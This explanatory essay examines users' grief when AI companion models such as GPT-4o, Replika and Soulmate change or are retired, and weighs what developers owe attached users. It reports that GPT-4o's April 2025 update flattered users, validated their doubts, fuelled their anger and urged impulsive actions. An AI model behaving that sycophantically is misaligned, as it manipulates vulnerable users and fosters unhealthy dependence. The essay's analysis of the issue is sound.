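Soulmate, another companion app, shut down some months after the Replika change. The researcher Jaime Banks collected written responses from 58 users around the time of the closure. According to Do and colleagues, most users experienced it as both an emotional and a technological event, and often described it as a metaphorical or literal death. Poonsiriwong and colleagues add that users moved between seeing it as a breakup, a death and the end of a product, and that some organised digital funerals.

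Soulmate users also tried to recreate their companions on other platforms after the app shut down, although a complete shutdown might seem to leave less room for hope than a change in behaviour. They could accept that the app was gone and still believe that the companion might live on elsewhere. How final the loss seems can therefore depend on the user's idea of what a companion is, as well as on what the company leaves running.

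### Whether anything persists

A user's sense of whether a companion has survived does not always match whether the software has changed, so Ru distinguishes between what a system preserves, what evidence of this reaches the user, and what the user concludes. If a company replaces a model without announcing it and the replies seem the same, the user has no reason to feel a loss. A few unusual replies from an unchanged model can also make a companion seem different.

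Ru's paper presents a theory about robots that people might live with for years, but it uses research on chatbots as evidence. Its central claim is that some features matter much more than others when users judge whether a companion is still the same, and that which ones matter depends on the relationship. A companion could keep every saved fact but lose the private joke by which its user recognised it. Several small changes, each acceptable alone, could also make a companion unrecognisable to its user.

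Ru cites two studies that provide some indirect support for this. In a 2013 experiment, an artificial character moved from one body to another. Its memory of earlier interactions affected how competent people thought it was, but was not enough to give them a strong sense that it was the same character. The second study was of people whose spouses had dementia. Their sense of a break in the relationship was associated with communication problems, difficult behaviour and dependence on help in daily life, but not significantly with overall cognitive decline. The experiment was short and the second study was about marriages, so neither shows how someone would judge an AI companion after months or years.

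Ru also predicts that people's judgements depend on how they believe a change came about. They might accept a robot as the same one if they think it has been repaired, but reject an identical robot if they think it is a new copy. GPT-5's statement that it was "not the same being" gave the forum member this kind of information, whether or not its replies sounded different. Ru expects users to accept a change more readily if they chose it themselves. No experiment has tested the whole theory.

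Fully explaining how users judge whether a companion has survived would not settle whether it has, and Ru leaves that question open. The answer depends largely on what a companion is. If it is inseparable from the model, every companion on GPT-4o in ChatGPT ended when OpenAI withdrew that model. If it is a way of responding, part of it can survive on another model that is given the right text. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees took roughly the second view after moving a companion from ChatGPT to Gemini: "I had to accept that he would be a little bit different".

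## What developers owe to users who are attached to a model

Pataranutaporn and colleagues concluded from the distress they found on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI that there is an "urgent need for continuity preservation mechanisms", meaning ways to keep a companion recognisable when its software changes. They also wrote that users' grief resembles bereavement, and inferred that developers "bear responsibility for the emotional stability" of people who become attached to their products. They did not say what a developer would have to do to meet that responsibility.

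Albrecht made this claim with her five co-authors, but she was more tentative on Mostly Human. She said that people, including regulators, don't yet know how to deal with systems that are so personal and change from day to day.

### From grief to responsibility

Posts about grief can't establish a responsibility on their own. The argument needs roughly these steps:

1. Updates and retirements harm some of the users who are attached to a companion.
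2. Developers can foresee this.
3. Developers control whether a change happens, or at least how it happens.
4. A company that can foresee a harm, and can reduce it at reasonable cost, ought to do so.
5. Developers therefore ought to reduce the harm that updates and retirements do to attached users.

The study's data are mainly relevant to step 1. The before-and-after comparison by Do and colleagues is stronger evidence for that step, but neither source shows how many users are harmed or how long the harm lasts.

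OpenAI's record is the best evidence for step 2. In August 2024, three months after launching GPT-4o, the company acknowledged that people might develop an "emotional reliance" on the model, according to AllSides' *This is our last day together* (2024). It singled out the model's ability to remember details about a user, which makes the product both more compelling and more likely to foster dependence. That autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 people use the chatbot daily for a month. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, who co-wrote the boyfriend study, took part in this research.

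Feeling bad could lead to heavy use as well as result from it, and a warning that users may become attached is not quite a warning that they may grieve. But the reaction of Replika's users in 2023 had already shown how a sudden change could affect people, and from August 2025 OpenAI had seen it happen with its own product. The group at risk was not tiny, either. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* gives OpenAI's later estimate that 0.15% of users showed heightened emotional attachment in a given week. That would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

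Pataranutaporn has remarked that people with an AI partner are in effect dating the company. He added on a podcast that one can almost guess the brand from a chatbot's reply. Some users seem to partly agree. When Lee and colleagues asked 43 people what influenced their relationship, the company came just behind the companion itself, and the difference was not statistically significant. A developer's control is limited, since a regulator can force a change and running old models costs money, but the developer nearly always decides how much warning to give users.

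Pataranutaporn also pointed out that a company that depends on subscriptions has a reason to train its model to keep people talking, for instance with praise and pet names. A developer that cultivated an attachment would owe more to the people who formed it. OpenAI gave a more innocent explanation for GPT-4o's flattery in spring 2025, saying in a statement quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

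Step 4 is a moral premise that data can't establish, though few people would reject it. Step 5 is a weaker claim than the one the MIT researchers made. Companies ordinarily have to reduce harms they can foresee, but responsibility for someone's emotional stability is closer to what a therapist takes on. The researchers give no argument for extending that responsibility to a software company.

Joel Lehman, a fellow at the Cosmos Institute, an AI and philosophy nonprofit, made a narrower criticism in Huckins's *MIT Technology Review* article. He thought the old Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things" no longer suits a company that has become something like a social institution. His complaint is about abruptness, and the five steps are enough to support it.

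### What users want, and whether they should have it

Many forum members would not want a company to look after their emotional stability. One listed a family, hobbies, friends and a fulfilling job before adding, "And still – I love my AI." Another said he was retired, was having a blast and would do as he pleased. A third compared choosing an AI over a man to choosing filet mignon over a "wrinkled gas station hotdog". Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that whoever designs protective measures should not dismiss such accounts. They favour education, informed consent and help from experienced members over rules about whom people may love.

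Many relationships with chatbots began by accident, and someone who opened ChatGPT for help with work never considered the risk of losing a partner. An appeal to choice could also be used to argue that adults can accept a product that may change, and that developers owe them little more than honesty about that, but this assumes that users knew what they were accepting.

Jennifer Pfister, who manages MIT's Advancing Humans with AI programme, was asked by Segall on the podcast which chatbot would be the safest partner for Segall's son when he is older. Pfister said children should not have a romantic relationship with any of them. She wanted children to do the hard work of a relationship, including dealing with friction. She also thought that a bot that always agrees was the wrong course for humanity. On this view, a developer has little reason to preserve a companion and a good reason to help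 people leave it. That still doesn't justify removing one overnight, because losing a companion suddenly can hurt even if the attachment was unwise.

Pataranutaporn's view falls somewhere between the two. He compared AI companionship to junk food for starving people, which relieves their hunger without necessarily nourishing them, but he also asked who researchers are to tell people what they deserve.

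Lee and colleagues place more of the responsibility on companies. Their participants complained that OpenAI made changes without explaining them, and some thought its safety rules existed to protect it from liability. The researchers argue that the risk is greater with a general-purpose chatbot than with a companion app, because companionship competes with the company's other goals. An update can make sense for the product as a whole and still disrupt a relationship. They also question whether rules that block companionship are reasonable when users intend to get around them. This last argument is weak, because people evade plenty of reasonable rules, but the researchers' demand for openness about changes does not depend on it.

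### When the behaviour users miss is unsafe

A duty to preserve continuity conflicts with safety if the behaviour users want back is dangerous. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a clear example. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company named emotional over-reliance as one of the safety concerns.

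In the same statement, OpenAI wrote that because so many people depended on one system for guidance, "we have a responsibility to adjust accordingly" (quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*). OpenAI concluded from this reliance that it had to change the model. The MIT researchers also start from users' reliance on the chatbot but ask for nearly the reverse, that developers keep companions recognisable.

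OpenAI withdrew the April version of GPT-4o within days, so people in August were mourning a different version. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* offers a fairer comparison. It reports that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies and was better at avoiding sycophancy and unhealthy emotional reliance.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. For prompts about psychosis, the share of replies that met the standards rose from 27% to 92%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The company targeted three areas, including emotional dependence on AI.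 A companion's devoted reply could therefore fail OpenAI's standards, in which case the company would have counted some of the changes that users experienced as loss as improvements.

Pataranutaporn described the same conflict on Mostly Human. His group found that GPT-5 improved on its predecessor, and that models whose makers had faced lawsuits improved a good deal. But people disliked the safer model and wanted to go back to the one that allowed a deeper relationship. He concluded that developers need to help people safely make the transition or end the relationship.

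The conflict may be only partial, because warmth and sycophancy are different things, and some of Lee and colleagues' participants valued a companion that disagreed with them. A developer could try to remove a model's flattery without losing its humour, but this would not satisfy users who miss the flattery or those for whom any change of model means losing the companion.

### Why OpenAI restored and then retired GPT-4o

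When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026, it said it had earlier brought the model back because some Plus and Pro subscribers wanted more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas to a new model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said it was now retiring the model because it had used this feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and add controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company also said the retirement would let it focus on the models most people use.

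OpenAI's announcement does not give sycophancy, emotional reliance or safety as a reason for retiring GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) linked the company's careful wording to users' attachment to a model known for pleasing people. Sycophancy would have been a better reason for retirement than low use, because it would apply however many people wanted the model. But giving that reason would have been awkward for OpenAI while it was still selling GPT-4o through the API, where other companies could build the model into their products.

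OpenAI did not say whether its 0.1% figure included free users, who had been unable to select GPT-4o since August. If it did, the model's share among people who could choose it was higher. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is a great many people.

OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, less than a month after it removed GPT-4o from the model menu. GPT-5.1 was one of two models that OpenAI had said were shaped by feedback from GPT-4o users. Subscribers who had moved a companion to GPT-5.1 because of that statement had to move it again.

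### What developers could offer

| Remedy | What the user gets | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Continued access | The same model, with the replies the user knows | Any unsafe behaviour continues, and the user stays dependent on the company's prices and goodwill |
| Advance notice | Time to save records, try other models and say goodbye | Weeks of dread, with the same loss at the end |
| Export of memories and instructions | A keepsake, and material for setting up the companion elsewhere | Endless attempts at repair, perhaps on a less careful system |
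| Planned ending | A clear statement that it is over, and help with what comes next | The user may feel rejected or patronised |

Continued access comes closest to what the protesters asked for, but it also gives the company more power over them. One forum member worried that companions would become too expensive to keep, or would start including advertisements in their replies. Concerns about emotional manipulation by companies appeared in 2.3% of posts in the 2025 study.

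Notice is easy to give, and it directly addresses Lehman's complaint. In 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers 15 days' notice, after Altman had promised "plenty". Notice of a retirement also doesn't cover smaller changes to a model that keeps its name. *"Death" of a Chatbot* proposes that developers assess how users are likely to understand each update or safety measure before releasing it, and that they run old and new models side by side for a while. The companion could also tell the user about the change in advance.

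A gradual change can still go badly. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025, it first cut their chat time. Some users described the change as "absolute hell". Poonsiriwong called the measure much needed but thought the company should have considered its effect on teenagers more carefully.

If exported files are in an open format, the developer can't later take them away. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend export as a way for users to make sense of the relationship afterwards. But saved conversations and letters also kept one user in their study trapped in a cycle of repairs. Users may also move an exported companion somewhere with fewer safeguards. Some participants in Lee and colleagues' study praised Grok for its lack of safeguards. Models that people can download and run themselves scored very low on the psychological benchmark that Pataranutaporn's group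 built. He attributed the low scores to nobody taking responsibility for these models.

### Four principles for a planned ending

In the 2025 study, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn called for ways to preserve continuity. Their later paper, *"Death" of a Chatbot*, which they wrote without Albrecht, focuses instead on how a developer can end a relationship well. They offer four principles and illustrate them with mock-ups of an app whose companion is a small cloud, chosen because people know that clouds don't last.

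- **Closure, not ambiguous loss.** The ending should be explicit, and users should be able to start it themselves. In one mock-up the app suggests finishing after a shy user has contacted a friend. In another the cloud itself proposes an ending. A shared ritual then acknowledges that the companion mattered, and states that it was not real or a substitute for people.
- **Restoration, not rumination.** This principle draws on the psychologists Stroebe and Schut, who hold that grieving people cope best by moving back and forth between facing the loss and getting on with life. After the ending, the app invites the user to "explore a new story" and lists social skills the user has practised, with examples from friendships and family.
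- **Practice, not artificial intimacy.** Role-play should be a rehearsal for real life. A user who is nervous about approaching someone at lunch tries out the conversation with a fictional character. A label and an exit button stay on the screen throughout, and afterwards the cloud asks what the user has learned.
- **Relatedness, not dependency.** The app should steer users towards other people. It reviews what they did well that month, suggests getting back in touch with a friend, and opens a box in which to write the message.

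Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested any of these designs on users. The evidence for the designs is indirect, and the case for closure is based partly on evidence from people who had chosen to end the relationship.

Developers also have to apply the last two principles long before a companion ends, so these would have done little for someone who learned in January 2026 that their partner of two years would be gone in two weeks. Closure and restoration could have helped that person, but the mock-ups carry a risk. Replika's users suffered because their companions seemed to reject them, and a cloud that announces the end of the relationship might have the same effect. Advice on making friends would also be of little use to the user with a family, hobbies and a job.

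The researchers recognize part of this problem. They accept that some people have no human relationships to return to, and they leave open whether their approach respects people who simply prefer an AI.

### Law and companies' promises

Pataranutaporn and colleagues want lawmakers to leave the technology legal but regulate systems that deliberately create dependency, exploit vulnerable users or manipulate people. They argue that a blanket restriction could remove therapeutic benefits without addressing what causes harm. They don't include abrupt updates among the behaviours to regulate, so their policy proposals would not enforce the responsibility they assign to developers.

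California's Senate Bill 243, the best-known American law on companion chatbots, sets no duties for the withdrawal of a model. It took effect on 1 January 2026. As signed, it requires operators to make clear that the chatbot is an AI where a reasonable person might think otherwise, to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and to take further precautions with users they know to be minors. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly concerns self-harm and reminders that the companion is not human. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call California's rules a promising first step and want lawmakers to extend them to cover how relationships with chatbots end.

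For now, legal pressure is more likely to cause sudden model changes than to soften them. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports that a court has combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. A company facing such claims has a strong reason to change a risky model quickly.

Users therefore have to rely mostly on voluntary promises when a developer retires a model. OpenAI said in its January announcement that it would always be clear about what was changing and when, but it did not commit to a minimum notice period for ChatGPT users or to preserving GPT-4o.

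In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It gave the loss to users who value a particular model as one reason, alongside safety, research and the possible welfare of the models themselves. It also published a trial support page for people changing models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, said these steps went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs.

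Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model. Anthropic gave exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, announcing on 23 November 2026 that the model was due to retire on 22 January 2027. But the policy is written for programmers, and its dates do not apply to the Claude app.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of the Claude app, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company chose this model partly because many users loved it. It had also considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model at release, so it did not have to decide whether to keep a popular model that it thought less safe. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number it keeps running.

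Anthropic says only that it hopes to make those models publicly available again at some point. This leaves open the possibility of their return, which OpenAI has not promised to do, but it fits poorly with the principle of closure because a user who has lost a companion on one of them has a reason to keep waiting.
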